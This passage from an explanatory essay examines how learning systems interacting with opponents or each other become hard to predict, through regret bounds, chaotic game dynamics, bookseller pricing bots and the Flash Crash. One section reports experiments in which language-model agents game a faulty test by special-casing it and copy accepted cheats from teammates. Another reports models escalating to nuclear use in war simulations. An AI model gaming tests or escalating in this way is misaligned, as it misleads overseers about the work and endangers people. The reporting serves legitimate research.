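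However, the impossibility results are worst cases. They prove that a sufficiently difficult opponent exists, not that a system is likely to meet one. Some of these opponents also do less harm than they could. In the example with A and B, the opponent never harms a learner that starts with B, although it could have made that learner lose every round too. It maximises regret, whereas a real enemy would usually want to maximise the learner's losses.

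### Guaranteeing a minimum without predicting the opponent

In a zero-sum game, a player can guarantee a minimum average payoff without knowing how the opponent will react, as the die-rolling drone does against a one-channel jammer. The highest payoff a player can guarantee this way is the *value* of the game. However, a strategy that provides this guarantee may gain nothing extra from a weak opponent. If the jammer always blocked the same channel, for example, a learning drone could soon avoid that channel, but the die-rolling drone would keep using it some of the time.

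*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that combines the two. At first it mostly plays the safe strategy and gives a little weight to a learning algorithm. Whenever the results suggest that the safe strategy is doing poorly, it doubles the learner's weight. If the safe strategy uses every action with some minimum probability, as the die does, the expected total loss is at most 1 more than with the safe strategy alone. For the drone, that means an expected loss of at most 26 seconds in a 100-second flight. Over a long enough contest, the algorithm also exploits weak opponents, though this guarantee assumes that they don't adapt. In 100 seconds, it isn't guaranteed to do better than the die.

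Similar guarantees exist for contests with many steps. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that start without knowing the rules and never see the opponent's actions. Achieving low external regret can then take exponentially many episodes. But a learner can still bring its average result close to the value of the game, even against an opponent that adapts freely. Its total shortfall grows roughly as *K*<sup>2/3</sup> over *K* episodes, and more slowly if the opponent rarely changes its policy.

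Another approach is to limit how much a learner risks on its beliefs about the opponent. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), every strategy the learner uses, including those it tries only to gather information, must have a worst-case expected payoff within a set distance of a safe strategy's. A wrong model of the opponent can then make the learner miss some extra winnings, but can't push its expected payoff below that floor. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a related method in which the learner computes a new strategy's worst case exactly before using it, which is feasible only in games small enough to solve.

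All these guarantees concern averages, so a single flight can still go much worse. They also depend on a correct list of what the opponent can do. If the jammer gets a second transmitter and can block two channels at once, the die-rolling drone will lose an average of 50 seconds in 100 instead of 25.

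## Why two learning systems can produce chaotic behaviour

A drone and a jammer can be hard to forecast even if neither makes random choices or changes its rules. If both learn, each one's next move depends on what the other has just done, and this feedback can magnify differences too small to measure. This behaviour is called *chaos*, and the weather is the usual example.

### How far ahead people can forecast a chaotic system

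In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting points grows exponentially at first. If the gap starts at δ<sub>0</sub>, then after time *t* it is roughly

δ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>

The growth rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, and 1/λ is the *Lyapunov time*, in which the gap grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. A forecaster who knows the starting point to within δ<sub>0</sub> and can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore look ahead about

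(1/λ) ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose the Lyapunov time is 10 seconds, and the forecaster wants to predict, to within 0.1, the probability that the drone will use channel 1. With a starting error of 0.0001, the forecast lasts about 69 seconds. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, which is another 69 seconds. If the error grew in proportion to time instead, the same improvement would make the forecast last about a thousand times as long.

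In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially while the quantities themselves stay within limits, as probabilities must, so the differences soon become as large as the whole range of possible values. Exponential growth alone is not enough for chaos: the gap between two savings accounts with the same interest rate and slightly different balances also grows exponentially, yet a bank can forecast both balances to within a fraction of a percent.

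### Two learners play matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A drone and a jammer with only two channels play the same game. The jammer gets 1 and the drone −1 if they choose the same channel, and the reverse if they don't. If both choose each channel half the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*.

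*Multiplicative weights* is a standard learning rule for such games. Each player gives every option a weight and chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by *e*^(ε × that option's payoff). The *step size* ε sets how fast the player learns.

Let *x* be the jammer's probability of choosing channel 1, and *y* the drone's. On average, channel 1 gives the jammer *y* − (1 − *y*) = 2*y* − 1, and channel 2 gives it the opposite. If both players update on these average payoffs, the new probabilities are

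*x*′ = *xe*<sup>ε(2*y*−1)</sup> / [*xe*<sup>ε(2*y*−1)</sup> + (1 − *x*)*e*<sup>−ε(2*y*−1)</sup>]

*y*′ = *ye*<sup>−ε(2*x*−1)</sup> / [*ye*<sup>−ε(2*x*−1)</sup> + (1 − *y*)*e*<sup>ε(2*x*−1)</sup>]

There is no chance in these formulas. They approximate players who meet many times between updates, so that luck in single rounds averages out.

Suppose ε = 1, the jammer starts with a 60% probability of choosing channel 1, and the drone starts at 50%. Both channels have the same expected payoff for the jammer, so its probabilities don't change. The drone's expected payoff is −0.2 on channel 1 and 0.2 on channel 2, so it multiplies its weights by 0.819 and 1.221, and its probability of using channel 1 falls to 40.1%. If the jammer had started at 61% instead, the drone's probability would have fallen to 39.2%.

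The table shows eight updates from each start. A player's *lead* is the total score of channel 1 minus that of channel 2, including the head start implied by its starting probability. The last column combines the differences in the two players' leads into a single distance.

| Updates | Jammer on channel 1, starting at 60% / 61% | Drone on channel 1, same two cases | Distance between the leads |
|---|---|---|---|
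| 0 | 60.0% / 61.0% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 50.3% / 50.4% | 31.0% / 29.3% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 18.0% / 16.1% | 47.6% / 46.9% | 0.14 |
| 6 | 36.6% / 33.7% | 92.6% / 93.4% | 0.18 |
| 8 | 95.1% / 94.9% | 88.2% / 91.2% | 0.33 |

The jammer tries to match the drone's channel and the drone tries to avoid the jammer's, but each responds to what the other was doing one round earlier, so both overshoot and the swings get wider. Meanwhile, the distance between the two cases grows almost eightfold. The probabilities grow apart less because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. When a drone already uses one channel almost all the time, even a large difference in leads barely changes how often it uses that channel.

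The two cases follow similar paths so far, and eight rounds don't prove that the game is chaotic. But wider swings take more rounds, since a lead can change by at most 2 per round. Two cases whose swings differ slightly in width will therefore gradually get out of step.

### Uncertainty grows even in zero-sum games

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proved that multiplicative weights magnifies uncertainty in almost all two-player zero-sum games. Economists had long treated these games as a model of stability because each player has a safe strategy.

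Their proof follows a whole region of possible starting points instead of two. Picture the players' accumulated scores as coordinates, and draw a small blob around the true starting point to represent a measurement error. Each update moves and distorts the blob. In matching pennies, their formula implies that one update multiplies its area by

1 + 16ε<sup>2</sup>*x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*)

This factor is always greater than 1 unless a player is completely certain. With ε = 1 and the jammer starting at 60%, it is 1.96 for the first update. It drops to 1.08 by the ninth update, when both players strongly favour one channel.

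For larger games, Cheung and Piliouras show that the volume of the blob grows exponentially as long as the probability of every option never falls below some fixed minimum and the step size is small enough. A blob with a large volume must contain points that are far apart, so the range of possible scores also grows exponentially. The only exceptions are trivial games, in which each player has a best move that doesn't depend on what the other does. The result also covers players with different step sizes and several related learning rules.

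The gap between two starting points grows much more slowly when the systems learn slowly. The Lyapunov time is at most on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup> rounds. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the gap doubles every two rounds if ε = 1, but takes about 13,900 rounds to double if ε = 0.01. For a drone and a jammer that update every second, 13,900 rounds last nearly four hours, which is longer than many flights.

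Each round changes a score by a limited amount, so in the long run the distance between two sets of scores can grow at most in proportion to time. The volume can't keep growing exponentially within limits that expand so slowly. Cheung and Piliouras use this to prove that every blob contains at least some starting points that lead to play in which a player almost abandons one of its options.

The paper's conclusion that "no meaningful prediction" is possible about day-to-day play in these games is too strong. The theorem shows that errors grow quickly during one phase of the contest, but the learners also nearly stop using some options, which helps predict what they will do next. The theorem does rule out the common assumption that a contest between two competent learners must settle down because its equilibrium is simple.

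### Random games with 50 moves on each side

Galla and Farmer studied how common complex behaviour is in larger games. They gave each of two players 50 possible moves, drew the payoffs at random, and simulated how the players learned. Each player's probabilities of choosing the 50 moves must add up to 1, so 49 numbers describe one player's strategy and 98 describe both.

The players in this model also choose moves in proportion to *e* raised to the power of a score, but they can forget old payoffs. Before adding the latest payoffs, a player multiplies each old score by 1 − α. If α = 0, all past payoffs count equally, and the rule is multiplicative weights. If α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its influence after about 69 rounds, and if α = 1, only the latest round counts. A second parameter, Γ, measures the correlation between the two players' payoffs. The game is zero-sum at Γ = −1, and the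 payoffs are uncorrelated at Γ = 0.

The players mostly settled on fixed strategies when the game was close to zero-sum and their memories were short. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, they mostly didn't settle. Some of these contests cycled regularly and some were chaotic. Other contests looked complicated for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point, so a tester who stopped early could have misclassified them.

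In the most complex example of chaotic play, the probability of a move could be very high for a short time and then fall as low as 10<sup>−72</sup>. Payoffs also fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as prices do in financial markets. A test during a quiet period would have revealed little about the bursts.

Chaos is harder to predict when it has a higher *dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the motion. If the dimension is low, an observer can search the record for moments similar to the present one and see what happened next. As the dimension grows, close matches become too rare to find in any realistic amount of data. Galla and Farmer found the highest dimensions when players had long memories and their interests were moderately opposed, with Γ around −0.6, but they don't know why. They conjecture that some games are impossible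 to learn with any method, but they simulated only one family of learning rules, which isn't enough to establish this.

### Why short memories make play more stable

Differences in memory explain why Cheung and Piliouras found that uncertainty grows in zero-sum games, while the near-zero-sum games in Galla and Farmer's simulations were often the stable ones. Cheung and Piliouras studied multiplicative weights, which keeps the full effect of every past round. The learning rule in Galla and Farmer's simulations includes forgetting, which shrinks every score a little in each round and can shrink differences faster than the game magnifies them.

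Matching pennies shows when this happens. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, analysed the same kind of forgetful learning in games with two moves per player. Their equations imply that small deviations from the equilibrium of matching pennies die out if

(1 − α)<sup>2</sup> + ε<sup>2</sup> < 1

and grow if the left side is greater than 1. Without forgetting, α = 0 and the left side is always greater than 1, so the equilibrium is unstable at any step size. With ε = 0.5, players have to forget at least 13.4% of their scores per round. With ε = 0.01, the step size in Galla and Farmer's main simulations, 0.005% is enough. At ε = 1, as in the table above, no amount of forgetting makes the deviations die out.

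Designers could therefore make a contest less chaotic by building a system that learns slowly and forgets quickly, although they control only one side of it. However, Pangallo and colleagues found that players who forget a lot relative to their step size can settle on a nearly even mix of moves that is far from any equilibrium. This does no harm in matching pennies, where an even mix is the equilibrium, but if one channel carried much better video than the other, a drone that forgets very quickly might make poor use of the difference.

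Pangallo and colleagues also found chaos in two-move games when players learned quickly and their incentives kept them switching moves in response to each other. This chaos was low-dimensional and looked like an irregular cycle. An opponent could learn to anticipate and exploit such a pattern, so behaviour that looks erratic to a tester may still be dangerously predictable. The opponent's attempts to exploit the pattern would then change it.

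These learning rules are simple, and modern systems often use neural networks instead. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of neural networks on four two-move games and estimated Lyapunov exponents from how the networks' parameters changed. The estimate was close to zero for three of the games and 0.039 for matching pennies, which corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about 26 steps.

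A positive exponent is evidence of chaos by the paper's criteria, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe the behaviour in matching pennies as cyclical. Their caution seems justified, because the networks also made random exploratory moves, and randomness can make two similar histories diverge without chaos. When exploration faded to zero during training, the networks settled. The experiment is better evidence that opposed neural networks can keep cycling than that they are chaotic.

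### Games that can simulate a computer

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because forecasters can't measure the starting point exactly. In some games, even knowing the exact starting point isn't enough to answer every question about future play.

The results concern *replicator dynamics*, which is what multiplicative weights becomes when the steps are infinitely small and time runs continuously. Biologists use the same equations to describe competing species. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of move *i*, it changes at the rate

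*x<sub>i</sub>* × (payoff of move *i* − average payoff)

so moves that do better than average become more common. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, showed that with suitable payoffs these equations can imitate almost any smoothly changing system. One of their games reproduces the Lorenz equations, the famous chaotic system associated with the "butterfly effect".

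A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that replicator dynamics in some games can simulate any *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The starting probabilities encode the program and its input. Play later enters a particular region of strategies if and only if the program stops with a particular output.

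The proof takes a system that already computes and turns it into a game:

1. Other mathematicians had constructed equations for a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere that can simulate any Turing machine.
2. Andrade and colleagues extend these equations to the space around the sphere, so that a point starting off the sphere is drawn towards it.
3. They shift the sphere so that all its coordinates are positive. The coordinates can then stand for the sizes of animal populations.
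4. A known method converts equations for populations exactly into replicator dynamics, with roughly one move in the game for each different term in the equations.

The conversion has to be exact because a small error could make the simulated computer do something else.

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. There is also no general method for deciding whether play ever reaches a given region. Such a method would solve Turing's problem, because one can translate any program into a game in which play reaches a particular region exactly when the program stops.

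A guarantee that a learning system will never enter a dangerous region is a bound on its behaviour. The theorem means that no single procedure can check such guarantees correctly for all games and starting points.

The result doesn't show that the question is undecidable for any particular drone or vehicle. Andrade and colleagues note that it may not apply to specific games and learning rules, such as matching pennies, where the formulas are simple enough to analyse directly. The constructed game is also very unlike a real contest. The proof guarantees only that about 10<sup>17</sup> moves are enough, though the true minimum is probably much lower. Both players have the same payoff table and start with the same strategy, so their strategies always stay identical, and nothing in the construction makes their interests opposed.

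Real digital systems also differ in having finite memories. If two deterministic programs interact only with each other, they must eventually return to an earlier combined state and then repeat themselves. In principle, a large enough computer could follow them until that happened and check every state along the way, although this might take longer than the age of the universe. Turing's argument also depends on there being no time limit. Whether play will enter a region within the next hour can usually be determined by calculating one hour of play.

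Andrade and colleagues proved a weaker result for multiplicative weights in separate rounds. With a small enough step size, the algorithm can simulate any Turing machine for a limited number of steps, but the errors from replacing continuous time with rounds may grow as the simulation runs. They left open whether it can simulate a Turing machine that runs indefinitely.

### What people can still forecast

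The most common reply to these results is that average play can be predictable even when play in individual rounds is not. In zero-sum games, the average strategies of many standard learners converge to an equilibrium or at least come close to one.

The matching pennies example shows why. With ε = 1, the jammer's lead rises by 2(2*y* − 1) in each round, where *y* is the drone's probability of using channel 1. After *T* rounds, the drone's average probability is therefore

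1/2 + (change in the jammer's lead)/(4*T*)

In the case that starts at 60%, the lead rises from 0.41 to 2.97 over the first eight rounds, and the drone's average is 58%. If the lead grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average approaches 50%, however wildly the drone swings.

That average is enough for some purposes but misleading for others. The drone later uses channel 1 more than three-quarters of the time for several rounds in a row, which a second jammer could exploit. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties. The average policy over many years may be moderate even though the country swings between extremes.

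The sequence itself can also sometimes be forecast for a while. Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras (2023), in *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, tested this on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player gains 0.25 from a tie and the other loses 0.25. The game is still zero-sum, but this small change makes some contests under replicator dynamics chaotic.

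Their method observes a short stretch of play, typically at only five moments, and searches for a formula that explains how the players change their strategies. It considers only formulas that make sense for a game. For example, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and players should move towards options with higher payoffs. In the chaotic game, its forecast error stayed below 0.01 for at least eight Lyapunov times.

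An error grows about 3,000-fold over eight Lyapunov times. To stay below 0.01 for that long, the forecast must have started with an error of only a few millionths. Such accuracy was possible because the play was simulated, the payoffs were known and the method could represent the true rule exactly. An engineer watching a real jammer would see which channels it used but not the probabilities with which it chose them. Estimating a single probability near 50% to within about 0.01 takes about 2,500 observations, and the jammer may have changed its strategy by then.

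Sometimes a chaotic system has long-run frequencies that people can calculate even after they have lost track of the sequence. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, studied drivers who repeatedly choose between two roads and all learn by multiplicative weights. Each road gets slower as more drivers use it. If a share *x* of the drivers takes the first road on one day, the share on the next day is

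*x* / [*x* + (1 − *x*)*e*<sup>*a*(*x*−*b*)</sup>]

where *b* is the equilibrium share and *a* grows with the number of drivers and their learning rate. Traffic settles at *b* if *a* is less than 2/[*b*(1 − *b*)], which is about 8.3 for *b* = 0.4. At higher values it can alternate between a few levels or become chaotic.

An *invariant measure* is a set of frequencies that stays the same as the system runs. It is *natural* if it describes the long-run behaviour from typical starting points in some region. Two forecasters with slightly different measurements will therefore agree on the frequencies even when they disagree about next month's traffic. Bielawski and colleagues showed how such measures give the long-run averages of costs and other quantities, and used simulations to locate the different kinds of behaviour.

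The frequencies contain information that average play leaves out. The average share on the first road is always *b*, even when behaviour is chaotic. The average cost of congestion, however, is at least as high as at equilibrium and usually higher. Suppose the two roads are identical and traffic alternates between 10% and 90% on the first road. The average share is 50%, the same as at equilibrium, but the total cost is 64% higher because most drivers are on the crowded road every day.

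These frequencies may still depend on the starting point. For one choice of *a* and *b*, Bielawski and colleagues found that traffic could settle into a cycle of either four days or six, depending on where it started. Small changes in *a* or *b* can turn chaotic traffic into a regular cycle. The model is also unusually simple, since a single number describes its whole state. For games that need many numbers, such as Galla and Farmer's with 98, working out the long-run frequencies is largely an open problem. For a drone and a jammer, such frequencies would also hold only until engineers on either side changed a learning rule.

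## What happens when many learning systems respond to one another

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon unintentionally priced *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, at millions of dollars. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen traced the prices to two simple programs. Amazon let outside sellers use algorithms that take rivals' prices into account, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011).

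### Two pricing programs

Once a day, a program used by the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each rule made some business sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper, and Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in.

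One full cycle multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so they rose by 26.8% a day and doubled about every three days. When Eisen's lab first saw the listings, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which puts bordeebook's price at about $2,198,177. Two cycles later, the formula gives $3,536,674 for bordeebook, and the price Eisen saw was $3,536,675.57. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. From there, the same two rules would have needed about 51 cycles to return to the peak.

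The prices grew exponentially, like a savings account, but not chaotically. Anyone who knew both multipliers could forecast them almost to the dollar, and Eisen and his colleagues discussed ways to exploit that. But each seller knew only its own rule. If profnath had tested its program against a rival with a fixed price, the program would have undercut the rival once and stopped. The growth came from the product of the two multipliers, which neither seller could have found by testing its own program alone.

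### Learning with more players

The pricing programs followed fixed rules. When systems learn, adding more of them can make it harder for any of them to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended Galla and Farmer's random two-player games to *p* players. It used the same learning rule, in which players forget a share α of their old scores in each round and learn with step size ε.

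If the players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many possible moves, learning reliably settles on a single outcome only if

α/ε > √(*e*(*p* − 1))

where *e* is about 2.718. With a step size of 0.01, two players must forget about 1.6% of their scores per round, ten players 4.9%, and 100 players 16%. A payoff then loses half its influence after about 42, 14 and 4 rounds respectively. For any fixed rate of forgetting, there is a number of players beyond which learning no longer reliably settles, so the range of stable settings shrinks towards nothing as players are added.

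Any forgetting of the past stabilises a zero-sum game between two players who learn slowly. But Sanders and colleagues found chaos in zero-sum games with three or more players, even when the players forgot some of the past.

These results rest mainly on calculation, because games with many players and moves are too big to simulate. A game with ten players and ten moves each has a table of 10<sup>11</sup> payoffs. The largest group that Sanders and colleagues simulated had five players with four moves each, and it was somewhat more stable than predicted by the formula, which assumes a very large number of moves. Like Galla and Farmer, they studied only one family of learning rules.

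Players can have trouble settling even with only two moves each. Chan and Galla (2026), in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game*, studied a game named after a physics model of disordered magnets. Each player picks one of two actions and uses it against every other player at once. If neither action has a built-in advantage, learning settles when

α/ε > (1 + Γ)/2

where Γ is again −1 for exactly opposed interests and 0 for unrelated payoffs. In simulations with 100 players and Γ = −0.5, where the threshold is 0.25, play settled at a ratio of 0.3 and stayed volatile at 0.1.

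The number of players doesn't appear in this condition because the model makes each pairwise game less important as players are added. In Sanders and colleagues' model, by contrast, a single opponent's change of move can replace a player's payoff with an unrelated one. Together, the results suggest that the strength of each player's influence on the others matters as much as the number of players.

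### How cheating spread among AI agents

Groups can also change behaviour when no model's weights change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial language models, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played, and about 16,000 of these ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

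Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so the check accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

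| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for team agents with an empty record, only 4 of 68 cheated.

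Agents cheated more often on later work if an earlier cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Group size was not the cause, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

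The spread of cheating partly determined which agents had cheating neighbours, so the 44% and 2% groups may have differed in other ways. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating. On the second network problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on the task.

Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may not hold in other settings. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts to spread in deployed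 systems.

### Why tests of single agents missed the effect

A tester who ran gpt-5.6-luna alone would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, and the measurement would have been correct. The mistake would be to use it as a frequency forecast for a team. If 16 agents each cheat independently with a probability of 7%, the chance that at least one does so in the first round is

1 − 0.93<sup>16</sup> ≈ 69%

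Once the record shows that cheat as accepted, the relevant rate is 94%. Repeatedly testing one agent with an empty record never reproduces the situation in which most of the cheating happens.

The weights were the same in both situations, so inspecting them for changes would not have helped either. The shared record acted as a memory for the whole team, and other agents wrote most of it. Vaid recommends that evaluators let an agent see other agents' graded work. That would catch copying, but evaluators would still have to guess what the other agents might write.

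### The Flash Crash

Automated systems can also drive each other's behavior faster than people can follow. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, U.S. share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) presents an investigation by staff of two U.S. regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the analysis.

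The May 6 flash crash centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a large seller used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales and then sold heavily themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

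Mother Jones (2010) quotes the staff's description of a "hot-potato" effect, in which these traders rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

The loop resembles the one between the booksellers. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* further trades within the minute. Leaving aside the effect of ordinary trading, the program's sales are then multiplied by 0.09(1 + *k*) each minute. If *k* is greater than about 10, sales keep growing even without ordinary trading, and a smaller *k* still adds to the selling. Much of the volume here came from the same contracts changing hands, so high volume was not a reliable sign of many willing buyers.

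Besides the loop, another cause was a shortage of buyers who wanted to increase their holdings. In the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., these buyers bought only about 50,000 contracts, while sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 in total, including about 35,000 sold by the program.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program kept selling until 2:51, as prices rose. The program's selling had helped push prices down, but it was not enough to keep them falling once other traders were willing to buy.

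### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asked in *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) whether military systems could produce runaway interactions like those in markets. The Flash Crash showed that fast automated trading systems can amplify one another's effects, but it did not show that weapons would do the same. Most direct evidence on military escalation between AI systems comes from simulations.

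Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The models could announce one intention and act on another, and could remember earlier shocks, he explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026). At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which have limited battlefield targets, in 20 of 21 games. When one side did, the other stepped back only 18% of the time, according to Jacobs in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that three games with deadlines ended in all-out strikes, two of them accidental.

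League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from Payne's. Their AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, including one that gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only in a third version, which gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the difference could come from the objectives, the menu or something else.

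If Payne's games were a random sample of games with his rules, a result of 20 out of 21 would put the true rate between about 76% and nearly 100%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the rate applies to any other game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reviews findings that escalation varies widely between models, and does not claim that models behave as real states do. The simulations show that some models can escalate each other to nuclear use, but they can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis.

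### Telling a malfunction from an attack

When a system fails in a military crisis, its owner may not know whether an enemy caused the failure, a source of confusion that the pricing programs lacked. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British government, used five scenarios to examine attacks on military AI. It found that ordinary malfunctions can be hard to distinguish from deliberate attacks, and attacks can be hard to attribute, which creates opportunities for miscalculation.

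Suppose a missile-warning system fails by itself on 1% of days and an attack always makes it fail. If its owner thinks there is a 0.1% chance of an attack on a given day, a failure raises that to about 9%. In a crisis, the owner might already put the chance at 10%, and the same failure then raises it to about 92%. The other side may see only the owner's response and take it as preparation for war.

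RAND's scenarios describe how this could happen but don't estimate how often it does. An earlier RAND study also gives reason not to overstate the threat. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI and found many infeasible because they required too much knowledge or impractical methods. However, an owner who mistakenly believes an attack has succeeded can still miscalculate.

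### Pauses, anchors and shared rules

After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), every U.S. exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. SEC (2010) slides also place the start of the rebound at the E-Mini pause, which suggests that pauses work, but nobody can observe what would have happened that afternoon without it.

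CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. A delay by itself does less. Slower learning only postponed the drift of the car that kept narrowing its gap. If the two booksellers had updated their prices weekly instead of daily, the prices would have peaked after 51 weeks instead of 51 days, which would have helped only if the owners had checked them. Delays can also make things worse when systems keep reacting to old information, as the drone and jammer did when they overshot in matching pennies.

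Tying a system's behaviour to something the others can't change is more reliable. If bordeebook had set its price at 70% of its formula's result plus 30% of a fixed $100 list price, each cycle would have multiplied the previous price by 0.7 × 1.2684, or about 0.89, and then added $30. The price would have settled at about $268.

Chan and Galla found a similar effect in their game. Learning became more stable when players had stronger built-in preferences for one action, because they reacted less to everyone else, but a strong preference is a weakness against an adversary such as the jammer. In a version where some players could sit out, a higher minimum payoff for taking part also stabilised play, because those players took part less often. Adding more of these optional players made play less stable at first, but past a certain share it could make play more stable again.

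In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked best before the system had approved the cheat. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The original acceptance rule rewarded cheating by every agent, so a shared rule can spread a failure as well as contain one.

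An exchange can halt all of its traders at once, but rival armed forces have no such mechanism. RAND recommends that governments agree with their adversaries on red lines and communication channels, and prepare fallback options for when an AI system fails. These measures might give leaders time to check whether a failure was an attack, but they depend on each side believing what the other tells it during a crisis.

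## What test runs and simulation can establish

If engineers fly a drone 30,000 times without a failure, they can put an upper limit on how often it fails, but they can't conclude that it never will.

### The limit from a clean record

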